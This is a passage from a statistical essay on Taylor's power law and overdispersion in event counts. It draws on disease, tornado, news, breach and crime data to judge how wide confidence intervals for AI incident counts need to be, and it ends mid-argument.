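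Ma and Taylor conclude that Taylor's law is universal because of this theorem. Xu disagrees, partly because no Tweedie distribution has an exponent between 0 and 1, although field studies have found exponents in that range. Cohen and colleagues also constructed a counterexample in which a population is multiplied at each step by 0.7 or 1.2 with equal probability. In the long run, it follows Taylor's law with b ≈ 0.69, which no Tweedie distribution allows, so the Tweedie family cannot be the whole explanation.

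### Does the law need a mechanism?

Enki and colleagues make a more basic objection to the convergence argument, which had been offered as a purely mathematical explanation of the law. The theorem applies only if the original distribution already has, in the limit, a variance proportional to a power of the mean, and they think this initial power relation "calls for a mechanistic rather than purely mathematical explanation". I find this convincing. The central limit theorem produces a normal distribution from almost any starting distribution, but Tweedie convergence keeps the exponent of the starting distribution. It can therefore explain why a particular distribution is a good approximation, but not why b is 1.3 in one system and 1.8 in another.

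An explanation from statistical physics has the same weakness. *Origins of Taylor's power law for fluctuation scaling in complex systems* (Fronczak and Fronczak, 2009) attributes the law to the number of detailed arrangements of a system that give the same total, such as the same number of birds in an area. However, the derivation uses Taylor's equation to work out that number, so it shows what a system that obeys the law must look like but not why so many systems obey it.

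In *A process-independent explanation for the general form of Taylor's Law*, Xiao, Locey and White (2014) examined the ways a total can be divided among groups, without assuming the law. Four incidents in two months, for example, can split as 4 and 0, 3 and 1, or 2 and 2. Larger totals have far too many splits to list, so they took totals and numbers of groups from 115 ecological data sets and drew 1,000 random splits for each combination. When they plotted the variances against the means on logarithmic axes, straight lines fitted well, and 85.1% of the exponents were between 1 and 2. The share was 75.0% when they treated 4 and 0 as different from 0 and 4.

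This shows that an exponent between 1 and 2 is weak evidence for any specific process, but it depends on giving every split the same weight, which real processes do not do. If four incidents fall independently into two equally risky months, the probability that all four land in the same month is 2/16, or 12.5%. With equal weights it is one in three, or two in five if the order of the months matters. Equal weighting therefore produces much more clumping than a Poisson process. When order matters and there are many months, it gives a variance of about mean + mean², the same as a varying rate with Ω = 1.

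Xiao and colleagues caution that their method is not a null model in the usual sense. It also predicted the exponents of individual data sets poorly, so something beyond the totals must determine b. Even with unordered splits, which worked better, the real exponent was outside the central 95% of simulated values for 40.0% of the comparisons across places and 28.6% of those across time.

I think Allegri and colleagues make the best case that the law needs no special mechanism. They assume only that each component of a system, such as a word or a species, has a Poisson count whose underlying rate varies. Each component's variance is then mean + Ω × mean², with its own value of Ω. On log axes, this curve bends from a slope of 1 to a slope of 2 around a mean of 1/Ω. Pooling components with different values of Ω in one plot blurs the bends into a roughly straight line, usually with a slope between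 1 and 2. As samples grow, more components pass their bend and the slope of the pooled line drifts towards 2, so Allegri and colleagues call the law transient.

They tested this on texts, microbes, Lego sets, stock trading and other data. Sorting components by Ω makes the curve fit almost automatically, so they estimated Ω on one half of the data and checked it on the other half. The estimates agreed well except in gene-expression data. They also compared the curve with a power law within groups of similar Ω. The curve fit better in 22 of 26 data sets, though sometimes only slightly. For Lego sets, the average fit scores were 23.75 and 23.77. The power law fit better in the other four data sets, all of them gene-expression data, possibly because of differences between donors or laboratory batches.

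Allegri and colleagues start from rates that vary, not from a power relation, so their argument avoids the objection to Tweedie convergence. It doesn't explain why the rates vary as much as they do, and they accept this, writing that their results "do not eliminate the need for mechanisms". They also assume that incidents are independent once the rate is given, so their formula doesn't cover cases where one incident sets off another.

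*Taylor's Law for some infinitely divisible probability distributions from population models* (Cohen and Huillet, 2022) gives another reason not to infer the mechanism from the shape of a distribution. It studies five families of distributions and finds that b depends on the parameters. The negative binomial, for example, can describe incidents that come in clusters or incidents whose rate varies. If only the number of clusters grows, D stays constant and b is 1. If the average rate grows and Ω stays the same, b rises towards 2. Both explanations would fit the same histogram of monthly counts, but they imply very different intervals for a busier year.

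Pooling can mislead a forecaster in a similar way. Take three invented categories of AI incident whose underlying rates vary by different amounts:

| Category | Mean per month | Ω | Variance | Slope if the category grew with Ω fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chatbots | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1.67 |
| Driverless cars | 10 | 0.5 | 10 + 50 = 60 | 1.83 |
| Deepfake scams | 100 | 0.1 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 | 1.91 |

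On logarithmic axes, the three points lie almost exactly on a line with slope b = 1.28, which is lower than the slope of any single category because Ω happens to fall as the mean rises. If Ω rose with the mean, the pooled exponent could exceed 2, so pooling does not guarantee a value between 1 and 2.

Suppose that deepfake scams double to 200 a month and their Ω stays at 0.1. The variance becomes 200 + 0.1 × 200² = 4,200, so D is 21. The pooled line predicts a variance of about 2,700 and a D of about 13. An analyst who used that line would make the interval about 20% too narrow, even though Taylor's law fitted the original three categories almost perfectly.

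## Has the law been found in other counts of reported events?

Much of the classic evidence for Taylor's law comes from direct counts of insects or trees. An AI incident database counts reports, so its numbers also depend on who noticed an incident, who wrote about it and when. Disease registers, storm records, news archives and lists of data breaches have the same weakness, but several are long enough to show how the variance changes as the mean grows.

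### Disease reports in England and Wales

Laboratories in England, Wales and Northern Ireland report the infectious organisms found in patients' samples to a national database. Enki and colleagues divided the weekly counts from January 1991 to June 2011 into 41 half-years and calculated the mean and variance of each organism's counts in each half-year. Each organism has its own Taylor plot with up to 41 points. A forecaster needs this version of the law, which compares periods within a single series.

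A half-year that includes a winter peak has both quiet and busy weeks, which would have inflated its variance. For the 1,015 organisms with reports in every season, they estimated how much each season raised or lowered the count and divided that effect out. This rescaling changes only a, so they allowed a to differ between January–June and July–December but kept one b for each organism.

J. N. Perry showed in 1981 that fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the variances, the obvious way to estimate b, gives values that are too low on average. One difficulty is that each variance is only an estimate, and an average of logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. Suppose the true variance is 8 in two half-years with the same mean, and the estimates are 4 and 12. Their average is correct, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives √(4 × 12), or about 6.9. If this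 shortfall were the same at every mean, it would affect only a, but it generally varies with the mean, so b is wrong too.

Enki and colleagues used gamma regression instead, which fits the curve a × mean^b to the variances themselves. It treats each estimated variance as a draw from a gamma distribution centred on the curve, with a spread proportional to its height. This keeps a few half-years with enormous variances from dominating the fit.

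They had enough data to do this for 1,737 organisms. In every case the points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, and most exponents were between 1 and 2. Enki, Noufaily and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011*, had used plain regression on 1,001 overdispersed organisms in the same database and found a lower range of slopes, mostly between 0.9 and 1.7. The lower range fits Perry's result, although the two analyses covered different sets of organisms.

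The table gives some of the exponents from the gamma regressions. The last two columns are illustrative calculations for an analyst who estimates D correctly but keeps using that value after the expected count doubles.

| Organism or disease | b | D after the mean doubles, as a multiple of the old D | How much too narrow the interval becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough | 1.06 | 2^0.06 = 1.04 | 2% |
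| Measles | 1.11 | 2^0.11 = 1.08 | 4% |
| *Salmonella enteritidis* | 1.27 | 2^0.27 = 1.21 | 9% |
| Cytomegalovirus | 1.36 | 2^0.36 = 1.28 | 12% |
| Norovirus | 1.63 | 2^0.63 = 1.55 | 20% |
| Influenza B | 1.81 | 2^0.81 = 1.75 | 24% |
| *Cryptosporidium* | 2.49 | 2^1.49 = 2.81 | 40% |

The exponent had no evident relationship with how a disease spreads. Whooping cough and influenza B both pass from person to person through the air, but their exponents are near opposite ends of the table. We can therefore infer little about b from the fact that a count consists of disease reports, except that b is probably between 1 and 2. Even that range has exceptions, since four organisms had exponents close to or above 2.5 and one strain of meningitis bacteria had a negative exponent.

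Enki and colleagues also tested whether the exponent matters in practice, using Public Health England's outbreak alarm. The alarm flags an organism when its weekly count is above a 99.5% upper prediction limit. They compared its limits, which assume a constant D, with those from a model whose variance grows as mean^b, for six organisms chosen to cover a range of exponents. The two models expected virtually identical counts, so the difference was almost entirely in the width:

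- At exponents of 1.05 and 1.19, the limits were very similar.
- At 1.36 and 1.82, the new limits were generally higher, and the gap grew with the exponent and the size of the count.
- At 2.14 and 2.49, the limits could be very different. The new ones were usually higher, except in the troughs of the seasonal cycle.

This is why they think exponents below about 1.4 cause little trouble unless counts are very high. They did not check the alarms against a list of real outbreaks, so their claim that a high exponent leads to false alarms depends on their model describing the counts well. The result also does not justify using a Poisson interval, because the alarm already allows for overdispersion.

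Some of the overdispersion in the register comes from reporting. Laboratories often send results in batches, so counts by date of report are more clustered than counts by date of sample. In the 2013 paper, Enki and colleagues found that switching from sample dates to report dates raised D by an average of 26% among organisms that were already overdispersed. The median increase was 4%, so batching had a large effect on only a few common organisms.

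The long-run trend can increase the variance much more than batching does. Weekly chlamydia reports had a mean of 1,480 and a standard deviation of 983 over the whole period, so the variance was about 650 times the mean. That variance includes twenty years of change in the number of reports, which is one reason to calculate variances within half-years.

### Tornado outbreaks in the United States

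US tornado records have a more serious reporting problem. The number of tornadoes reported each year has risen greatly since the 1950s, but most of the increase is in weak tornadoes that people would once have missed or ignored. Better reporting could raise both the mean and variance of such a count even if the weather did not change.

Tippett and Cohen (2016), in *Tornado outbreak variability follows Taylor's power law of fluctuation scaling*, studied 1,361 tornado outbreaks from 1954 to 2014. They defined an outbreak as six or more tornadoes with successive starts no more than six hours apart. For each year, they calculated the mean and variance of the number of tornadoes per outbreak. The mean grew by 0.66% a year and the variance by 2.89% a year. Under Taylor's law, the variance grows b times as fast as the mean in percentage terms, so b should be about 2.89/0.66, or 4.4. The line through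 the yearly points had a slope of 4.3, far above the usual range of 1 to 2.

The number of outbreaks per year had no significant trend. What changed was the size of the clusters, so the cluster formula from the previous section, D = E[K²]/E[K], gives a sense of the consequences. The fitted line implies a variance of about 24 when outbreaks average 10 tornadoes, and about 135 when they average 15. If outbreaks themselves were Poisson, the yearly total of outbreak tornadoes would have

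D = (24 + 10²)/10 ≈ 12 in the first case, and

D = (135 + 15²)/15 = 24 in the second.

The average outbreak would be only 50% larger, but the dispersion ratio of the yearly total would double.

Tippett and Cohen checked whether changes in reporting could have produced the result. They left out the weakest category of tornado from the start, and the yearly number of remaining tornadoes had no significant trend. They also repeated the analysis for 1977 to 2014, because officials did not routinely survey damage before 1977. The variance again grew about four times as fast as the mean. When they included only even stronger tornadoes from that period, b was 3.65.

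Their best check used weather data instead of tornado reports. From data for 1979 to 2013, they calculated an index of how favourable the atmosphere was to large numbers of tornadoes. Its mean rose by 0.63% a year and its variance by 2.43%, with a b of 3.54. The index is an imperfect substitute, since its yearly correlation with the number of tornadoes per outbreak was 0.56, or 0.34 without the extreme year of 2011. But a change in how people report tornadoes cannot alter measurements of wind and heat, so reporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

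The definition of an outbreak may still have raised the exponent, because it requires at least six tornadoes and a fixed minimum changes slopes on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the number of tornadoes beyond the sixth has mean m and variance m + m². If outbreaks average 10 tornadoes, m is 4 and the variance is 20. If they average 15, m is 9 and the variance is 90. The slope is log(90/20)/log(15/10) ≈ 3.7 against the full size of the outbreak, but log(90/20)/log(9/4) ≈ 1.9 against the excess over six. The same variation gives an unusually high exponent or an ordinary one, depending on whether the first six tornadoes are counted. An AI incident database that recorded only harms with some minimum number of victims would cause the same problem for anyone applying Taylor's law to the number of victims.

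Tippett and Cohen suggest that the steep slope comes from random multiplicative growth, the model in which b can exceed 2. Its formula predicts a slope of 3.98, close to the observed value. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the confidence interval for the average yearly growth factor includes 1, where the formula does not apply.

### A law without any change in the underlying distribution

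They also measured severity by multiplying each tornado's path length by its rating on a damage scale and adding up the results for each outbreak. This measure followed Taylor's law too, with a b of 2.77. Neither its mean nor its variance had a significant trend from 1954 to 2014, so growth could not explain why it followed the law.

Chance alone can make the variance of outbreak sizes rise with the mean. Suppose every outbreak in every year comes from the same skewed distribution, in which most values are small and a few are huge. Years that happen to include a huge outbreak will have a higher mean and a higher variance than years that don't. Plotting each year's variance against its mean then produces an upward slope, even though the distribution is the same every year.

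The size of the slope follows from standard results about samples. For samples of size n, the covariance between the sample mean and the sample variance is μ₃/n, where μ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. The variance of the sample mean is variance/n. Dividing one by the other gives the expected change in the sample variance for each unit change in the sample mean, which is μ₃/variance. Taylor's law concerns proportional changes, so this has to be multiplied by mean/variance:

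b ≈ μ₃ × mean / variance².

For a Poisson count, the mean, the variance and the third central moment μ₃ are all equal, so the exponent b is 1. For the tornado measure, Tippett and Cohen calculated an exponent of 2.71, close to the observed 2.77. They had to leave out two outbreaks, in 1974 and 2011, which were more than 26 standard deviations above the mean of the rest and made the prediction unstable. The match therefore supports the sampling explanation but does not rule out others.

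This can mislead anyone who looks for Taylor's law in a single series of AI incidents. A negative binomial count with a mean of 10 and Ω = 0.1 has a variance of 20 and a μ₃ of 60, so sampling alone gives b ≈ 60 × 10/20² = 1.5. An analyst could plot one point per year, find that the points lie close to a line with a slope of about 1.5, and conclude that D will rise as incidents become more common. But if incidents then increased only because clusters became more numerous, D would stay at 2. To learn how D responds to growth, the analyst needs periods in which the expected count itself differed.

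### News coverage

The two previous examples concern events that someone later reports. For AI incidents, the reporter is often a journalist, so the statistics of news coverage are also relevant. *Modelling of temporal fluctuation scaling in online news network* (Chołoniewski, Sienkiewicz and colleagues, 2018) analysed 22 million articles that more than 10,000 online outlets published in 2016 on eleven topics, including Donald Trump, the European Union and football. Each data point was the mean and standard deviation of one outlet's number of articles on a topic per time window.

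Their exponents are for the standard deviation, so the values of b below are twice theirs.

| Topic | b with 10-minute windows | b with 3-day windows |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1.11 | 1.57 |
| Football | 1.11 | 1.48 |

In all eleven topics, b followed a similar pattern across three ranges of window length. For windows shorter than about 15 minutes, b was only slightly above 1 and barely depended on window length. From 15 minutes to a day, it rose much faster, by roughly 0.15 to 0.2 for each tenfold increase in length on these two topics. Beyond a day, it kept rising, sometimes at a different rate.

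If successive windows were independent, b would be the same at every length, so its rise suggests that coverage persists from one window to the next, especially at busier outlets. Outlets publish almost independently over a few minutes but follow the same stories over several days. If b kept rising at the same pace, it would be about 1.7 for monthly windows, which analysts of AI incidents often use. This extrapolates from three days to thirty, so it indicates only that a daily exponent should not be applied to monthly counts.

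These exponents do not describe most outlets. Chołoniewski and colleagues excluded every outlet that published less than one article a week on the topic, because having so few articles is enough to make b = 1. Only 3,349 of the 11,989 outlets that wrote about the European Union met this threshold.

They also simulated how stories spread. In their model, an outlet that runs a story may prompt linked outlets to copy it, and outlets are more likely to copy stories with more "hype". Copying produced clusters of articles, which added variance but left b at about 1, even when hype varied widely between stories. The cluster mechanism predicts this when clusters are independent. The exponent rose to about 1.5 only when stories with similar hype came close together in time. This created whole periods of unusually contagious news, which made the variance grow faster than the mean. They acknowledge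 that other models could produce the same exponents.

Filing all the articles about one event under a single incident can remove the first effect from an AI incident database. The second is harder to remove, because a wave of press attention may also add minor incidents that journalists would otherwise have ignored.

### Data breaches, malware and crime

Data breaches are probably the closest match to AI incidents, because they involve technology failures and attacks that organisations would often prefer not to publicise. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) examined 2,253 publicised US breaches from 2005 to 2015. The number per day was far from Poisson but fitted a negative binomial distribution well. Edwards and colleagues suggest that breach rates may differ between groups and organisations. They also note that companies may announce breaches on Fridays or before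 holidays to reduce press attention, which would cluster the announcements even if the breaches themselves were spread out.

Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, combined this source with another and counted hacking breaches of more than 10,000 records in six-month windows. They allowed for a trend and estimated growth of 8% a year. The variance was about twice the mean in 2005 and 3.5 times the mean by 2017. With those values, the coverage of a 95% Poisson interval for the long-run mean would have fallen from 83% to about 71%. They fitted a negative binomial with a constant Ω of about 0.07, which forces D to rise with the mean, so the rise in D is not independent evidence of Taylor's law.

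Both studies found that counts of very large breaches were compatible with a Poisson distribution. Rarity alone could explain this, so it is weak support for using Poisson intervals for the most serious incidents. Edwards and colleagues studied 214 breaches of at least 500,000 records over more than ten years, or about 0.05 a day. Even if Ω were 1, the daily D would be only 1.05, which is very hard to distinguish from 1. Wheatley and colleagues studied 88 hacking breaches of more than a million records, about 3.5 per half-year. Their best estimate of Ω was 0.22, which gives a D of about 1.75. The test could not exclude a D of 1, although the estimate was not close to it.

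Counts for the most recent windows can also be too low, because some events are reported late. Breaches added to one of the databases in late 2012 had happened an average of 190 days earlier. Wheatley and colleagues found that the last two years of their data had about 80% of the usual number of breaches of more than 50,000 records, and they attribute the apparent fall to breaches not yet reported. Widening the interval would not correct the low count.

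*Malware in the future?* (Bakdash, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger dispersion ratio. It covers 9,302 malware infections that analysts confirmed over 366 weeks at a company or agency providing computer security to the US Department of Defense and its partners. The mean was about 25 infections a week, and the variance was 15 times the mean. There were real bursts, but an unknown part of the ratio reflects growth in exposure, because the provider gained customers and the yearly number of infections closely tracked the number of customers. The customer numbers are secret, so outsiders can't separate the two effects.

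The exponent b can differ between categories within the same set of crime reports. In *Fluctuation Scaling, Taylor's Law, and Crime*, Hanley, Khatun and colleagues (2014) fitted the law to monthly reports from police neighbourhoods in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire. The exponent was 1.06 for violence, which they describe as close to Poisson, and 1.29 for burglary. Neither exponent differed significantly between the two counties, but the constant a did for burglary. Two places with the same b can therefore need intervals of different widths at the same mean.

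### How AI incident counts differ

Overdispersion is common in all these registers, and it tends to be greater for more frequent events. The exponents range from about 1 for violent crime and whooping cough to more than 4 for tornado outbreaks. They depend on the category, the length of the window and what is counted, so none of them can be applied to AI incidents.

AI incident databases have far less data for estimating their own values. The disease register covers more than 9 million samples over twenty years, while the AI Incident Database had 1,200 incidents of all kinds by October 2025, according to Abraham and colleagues. Their self-driving series never had more than four incidents in a month and averaged about 0.13 a week. That average is well below one article a week, the rate at which the news study stopped estimating exponents.

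The link between events and reports is also weaker. Laboratories report infections routinely, whereas the AI Incident Database relies largely on the press. Abraham and colleagues compared the database's monthly self-driving incidents with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The correlation was only 0.12 and was not statistically significant, even allowing for delays of up to six months. A Taylor exponent estimated from the database could therefore describe press coverage much better than collisions. Most kinds of AI harm have no mandatory register to compare with, and no equivalent of the weather data that Tippett and Cohen used.

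The choice between counting incidents and counting articles matters even more than it does for diseases. Abraham and colleagues' variance-to-mean ratio of 12 to 14 appears to come from counts of reports. When they counted self-driving incidents by month of occurrence, the variance was 0.75 and the mean 0.62, a ratio of only 1.2. By the cluster formula, these figures can both be right. The 75 incidents led to 565 articles, an average of 7.5 each. If incidents were Poisson and each led to exactly 7.5 articles, the ratio for articles would be 7.5, and it would be higher if some incidents received much more coverage than others. Deepfake incidents were more overdispersed, with a ratio of 1.85 after adjustment for the availability of deepfake software, but still far below 12.

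## Does the law matter when incidents are sparse?

Self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database average less than one a month, and counts that small look Poisson almost regardless of what produces them. Suppose a window is so short that it contains either one incident, with probability p, or none. The mean count is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so

D = p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p,

which approaches 1 as the window shrinks. Koyama (2014), in *On the spike train variability characterized by variance-to-mean power relationship*, uses this argument to show that D tends to 1 whatever the Taylor exponent is in longer windows.

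Eisler and colleagues found the same effect in records of emails sent by Enron employees and documents sent to a university printer. Users generally averaged fewer than four events per thousand seconds, so D in one-second windows would be above 0.996. Windows this short produce an exponent of b = 1 automatically, so the exponent is not evidence of how people send emails.

When the underlying rate varies, D = 1 + Ω × mean, so D increases linearly with the mean count. If Ω = 0.25, for example, the standard deviation of the underlying rate is half its mean.

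| Expected count | D | Width needed, as a multiple of the Poisson width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 6 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 1 + 0.25 × 100 = 26 | 5.10 |

The underlying rate varies equally in every row. A Poisson interval ignores this variation, which makes it about 2% too narrow at an expected count of 0.2, but at 100 it should be five times as wide.

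A Taylor line with b above 1 cannot continue indefinitely towards smaller counts. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, D at a mean of 0.2 would be √0.2, or about 0.45. But incidents come in whole numbers, so D at that mean is at least 0.8, its value when 20% of windows have one incident and the rest have none. The line therefore has to bend towards a slope of 1 as incidents become sparse.

### An exponent of 1 that comes from arithmetic

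Sparse categories can also create the appearance of a Taylor's law with b = 1. Suppose a category had one incident in n windows. Its sample mean is 1/n. The squared deviations from that mean add up to

(1 − 1/n)² + (n − 1) × (1/n)² = (n − 1)/n,

and dividing by n − 1 gives a sample variance of 1/n. The mean and variance are exactly equal, whatever process produced the incident.

Three categories with one incident each in 12, 60 and 120 months would fall exactly on the line with a = 1 and b = 1. If all three had 120 months of data, they would share a single point on that line. Categories with a few more incidents stay close to the line as long as no two incidents fall in the same month. For example, four separate incidents in 120 months give a D of 116/119, or 0.97. With only two incidents in 120 months, D can only be 2 if they share a month or 118/119 if they do not.

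These points can lower the exponent fitted to a whole set of categories. For example, three invented categories with means of 10, 30 and 100 incidents a month and Ω = 0.25 have variances of 35, 255 and 2,600. A straight line fitted to variance against mean on logarithmic axes has a slope of 1.87. Adding three categories that each had one incident in 120 months reduces the slope to 1.28.

Allegri and colleagues found this effect in real data. When they cut every sample to 100,000 items and then included rarer components, the fitted exponent fell. The study of news coverage left out the quietest outlets for the same reason.

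### How many incidents does a window need?

In *Temporal fluctuation scaling in nonstationary counting processes*, Koyama (2013) investigated how large counts must be before Taylor's law becomes visible. Koyama studied the electrical spikes of nerve cells, but the mathematics applies to any sequence of events.

The model starts from a renewal process, in which the intervals between events are independent draws from the same distribution. Koyama assumes that the intervals follow a power law of their own:

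variance of the interval = κ × (mean interval)^q.

A Poisson process has q = 2 and κ = 1, because the standard deviation of its intervals equals their mean.

The next step is to convert intervals into counts. Let the intervals have mean m and variance s². A long window of length t holds about t/m events. The waiting time for that many events is the sum of t/m independent intervals, so its variance is s² × t/m. An error of m in the waiting time changes the count by about one event, so dividing by m² gives

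variance of the count = s² × t/m³.

Dividing this by the mean count, t/m, gives D = s²/m². Substituting κ × m^q for s² then gives

D = κ × m^(q − 2) = κ × rate^(2 − q),

where the rate is 1/m. Under Taylor's law, D is proportional to the mean to the power b − 1. The two exponents are therefore related by

b = 3 − q.

For illustration, suppose incidents are 10 days apart on average, with a standard deviation of 20 days. Then D is 400/100 = 4. If the average interval falls to 5 days, the result depends on q:

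- If q is 1, the variance of the interval halves to 200. D rises to 200/25 = 8, and b is 2.
- If q is 2, the variance falls to 100. D stays at 4, and b is 1.
- If q is 3, the variance falls to 50. D drops to 2, and b is 0.

This derivation requires windows with many events. To see what happens in shorter ones, Koyama simulated 10,000 sequences of events for each of these three values of q. The rate rose and fell smoothly between 0.02 and 0.06 events per unit of time, following the same path in every sequence. Koyama cut the sequences into windows, calculated each window's mean and variance across the 10,000 sequences, and fitted a line to the results on logarithmic axes.

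The slope approached 3 − q as the windows became longer and 1 as they became shorter. With windows 40 time units long, which contained between 0.8 and 2.4 events on average, the predicted law held approximately wherever the average was above about one. With windows one unit long, the variance nearly equalled the mean and the three processes were hard to tell apart.

The threshold is not always one event per window. Koyama and Kobayashi (2014), in *Fluctuation Scaling in Neural Spike Trains*, found that windows with an average of five events were enough. Rajdl, Lansky and Kostal (2020), in *Fano Factor*, found that D approaches 1 much more slowly for some distributions of intervals than for others. If very short intervals are common, two events can easily fall in the same window even when the average count is low.

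An exponent can also become detectable before it makes a Poisson interval much less accurate. Koyama chose κ so that D would be 1 at the average rate of 0.04. For q = 1, the long-window formula then gives a D of 0.5 at the lowest rate and 1.5 at the highest. Although the exponent b is 2, a Poisson interval would be at most 18% too narrow, and it would be too wide when the rate was low.

The simulations also provided 10,000 counts for each window, one per run, from which to calculate a variance. No incident database has this advantage. For a Poisson count with a mean of 1, the standard error of that variance is about 2% of its true value. Neuroscientists can get some of the same benefit by showing an animal the same picture repeatedly, and Koyama's 2014 analysis of real recordings used only those with at least 50 repeats.

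We have only one history of AI incidents, so each month has a single count. To estimate a variance, an analyst has to pool several months and assume that they all had the same expected count. With twelve such months and a mean of 1, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 50% of the true variance. A slope that was clear in Koyama's simulations could easily be undetectable in one year of monthly incident counts.

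### Why shorter windows do not help

Weekly counts look nearly Poisson, but the D of their yearly total can be much larger than the weekly D. A Poisson interval for the year depends on that total, so it can be too narrow even if incidents are counted by week and then added up.

Suppose a system has 0.2 incidents a week on average, or 10.4 a year, and Ω is 0.25. Each week has a variance of 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.21 and a D of 1.05. The yearly D depends on how long a change in the underlying rate lasts:

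- If the rate varies independently from week to week, the weekly variances add up to 52 × 0.21 = 10.92. Dividing by 10.4 gives a D of 1.05, the same as for one week.
- If a high or low rate lasts all year, the yearly total has a variance of 10.4 + 0.25 × 10.4² = 37.44. Dividing by 10.4 gives a D of 3.6.

In the second case, n windows with the same underlying rate have a total with

D = 1 + Ω × n × mean,

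where the mean is the expected count in one window. The interval for the long-run yearly rate should then be 1.9 times as wide as the Poisson interval, which would cover that rate only about 70% of the time.

The weekly counts from that year would not reveal the problem, because all 52 weeks share the same rate and their counts vary around it exactly as Poisson counts would. The analyst should expect a sample D of 1, and dividing the weeks into days would not change this. The Poisson interval is still correct for the observed year's own rate, as in the earlier example of a rate that changes between years.

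Many changes in the rate would last longer than a week but less than a year. If the rate stays constant for k weeks before an independent one replaces it, the year consists of 52/k independent blocks. D = 1 + Ω × k × 0.2 for each block and for the year's total.

| How long each rate lasts | D of the yearly total | Width needed, as a multiple of the Poisson width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.05 | 1.02 |
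| 4 weeks | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 13 weeks | 1.65 | 1.28 |
| 26 weeks | 2.30 | 1.52 |
| 52 weeks | 3.60 | 1.90 |

In each row, D − 1 is Ω times the number of incidents expected while one rate holds, which is the expected yearly total divided by the number of independent rates that year.

Physicists make the same division when they count photons from a source of fluctuating brightness. *Biophotons, coherence and photocount statistics* (2015) estimates the number of independent periods by dividing the length of the counting window by the coherence time, which is how long the brightness stays correlated. *Photon counting statistics using a digital oscilloscope* explains that the fluctuations average out when the window is much longer than the coherence time. In real thermal light, the coherence time is far below a hundred-millionth of a second, so ordinary photon counts look Poisson. To observe the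 extra variance, the oscilloscope experimenters had to build a light source that fluctuated much more slowly.

McCune, Golding and colleagues (2026), in *Transcription rate dynamics and RNA copy number noise*, derived limits on D for a similar problem in cells. A gene produces RNA molecules at a varying rate, and each molecule later breaks down at random. The number of molecules present reflects production over roughly one molecular lifetime, so that lifetime acts like a window. If the production rate changes on a much shorter timescale than the lifetime, D approaches 1, which they call the "Poisson floor". If it changes much more slowly, D approaches a "slow-fluctuation ceiling". For a gene that switches randomly on and off, D is exactly halfway between the two when the correlation time of the switching equals the average molecular lifetime.

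The ceiling applies when the window is fixed. If the window is very long, D can grow without limit as changes in the rate become more persistent. Rajdl and colleagues give a formula for a process that alternates between two average intervals. Suppose incidents are 5 days apart on average in one state and 15 days apart in the other, and that after each incident the process switches state with probability p. If the intervals are exponentially distributed within each state, D in a long window is

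D = 1 + (1/p) × (15 − 5)²/(15 + 5)² = 1 + 0.25/p.

D is 1.25 if the process switches after every incident, 3.5 if p is 0.1, and 26 if p is 0.01. The average interval is 10 days in all three cases, and D would be near 1 in all three if the windows were very short.

As with news coverage, b rises with window length for emails and printing. Eisler and colleagues found that b for emails rose from about 1.04 with windows of a few seconds to 1.44 with windows of nearly eight hours. For printing, it rose from 1.14 to 1.66.

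The reliability of a Poisson interval depends on the expected total count behind it and on how long changes in the rate last. Even with a low weekly or monthly mean, the interval can still be unreliable if it covers many weeks or months with the same unusual rate. A large total can be nearly Poisson if the rate changes often enough for its fluctuations to cancel.

### Choosing a window

An analyst can look for persistence by calculating D for several window lengths. Suppose again that a system averages 0.2 incidents a week, Ω is 0.25, and each rate lasts 13 weeks. The table shows what ten years of data would provide if the long-run mean never changed. The last column gives the approximate standard error of D for a Poisson count, √(2/(number of windows − 1)).

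| Window | Number of windows | Expected D | Standard error for a Poisson count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 520 | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| 4 weeks | 130 | about 1.20 | 0.12 |
| 13 weeks | 40 | 1.65 | 0.23 |
| 52 weeks | 10 | 1.65 | 0.47 |

Weekly windows are numerous, but their expected D is less than one standard error above 1. Yearly windows have a higher D, but ten of them are too few to estimate it well. The 13-week windows offer the best chance of detecting overdispersion because they are as long as the rate changes last, and their D is almost three standard errors above 1. (This assumes that the windows line up with the changes, and D would be lower if they did not.)

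D levels off in this example once the window is longer than 13 weeks, but it doesn't always. *Fractal features of dark, maintained, and driven neural discharges*, a study of nerve cells in the visual system of cats, describes processes whose rates have such a long memory that D keeps growing as a power of the window length. A trend in the expected count can also make D rise with window length, so a rising D is not proof of persistent random changes.

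Comparing D between categories also requires care. If chatbots have 20 incidents a month and delivery drones have 0.2, their values of D will probably differ even if both rates are equally erratic. Rajdl and colleagues recommend comparing D only between windows with the same expected number of events. A one-month window for chatbots would therefore require a 100-month window for drones, longer than many AI products have existed.

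A Taylor plot, by contrast, needs the same window length for every category. Koyama and Kobayashi stress that their law applies when the rate changes and the window length stays fixed. If the rate stays fixed and the window gets longer, the mean and variance of a stationary renewal process's counts eventually grow in proportion, which gives a slope of 1 whatever the process's Taylor exponent. Mixing monthly counts for busy categories with yearly counts for quiet ones would therefore distort b.

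### Rare clusters at low means

The reassuring results for sparse counts don't hold when incidents come in clusters. Suppose faulty software updates occur once every 20 weeks on average, and each causes four incidents on the same day. The mean is 0.2 incidents a week, as before, but D is 4 whether incidents are counted by day, week or year. The argument for short windows fails here because it assumes that no window contains more than one incident. Eisler and colleagues avoided this problem in the email data by counting a message sent to several people as a single email.

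If each update's four incidents are instead spread over a month, daily counts will look nearly Poisson. The yearly total will still have a D close to 4, because the four incidents will usually fall in the same year.

Clusters can break a Poisson interval even when the expected total is very low. Suppose a system averages one incident a year. As in the earlier example with an expected count of 1, the exact 95% interval misses the true rate only when the count is 4 or more. How often this happens depends on the process:

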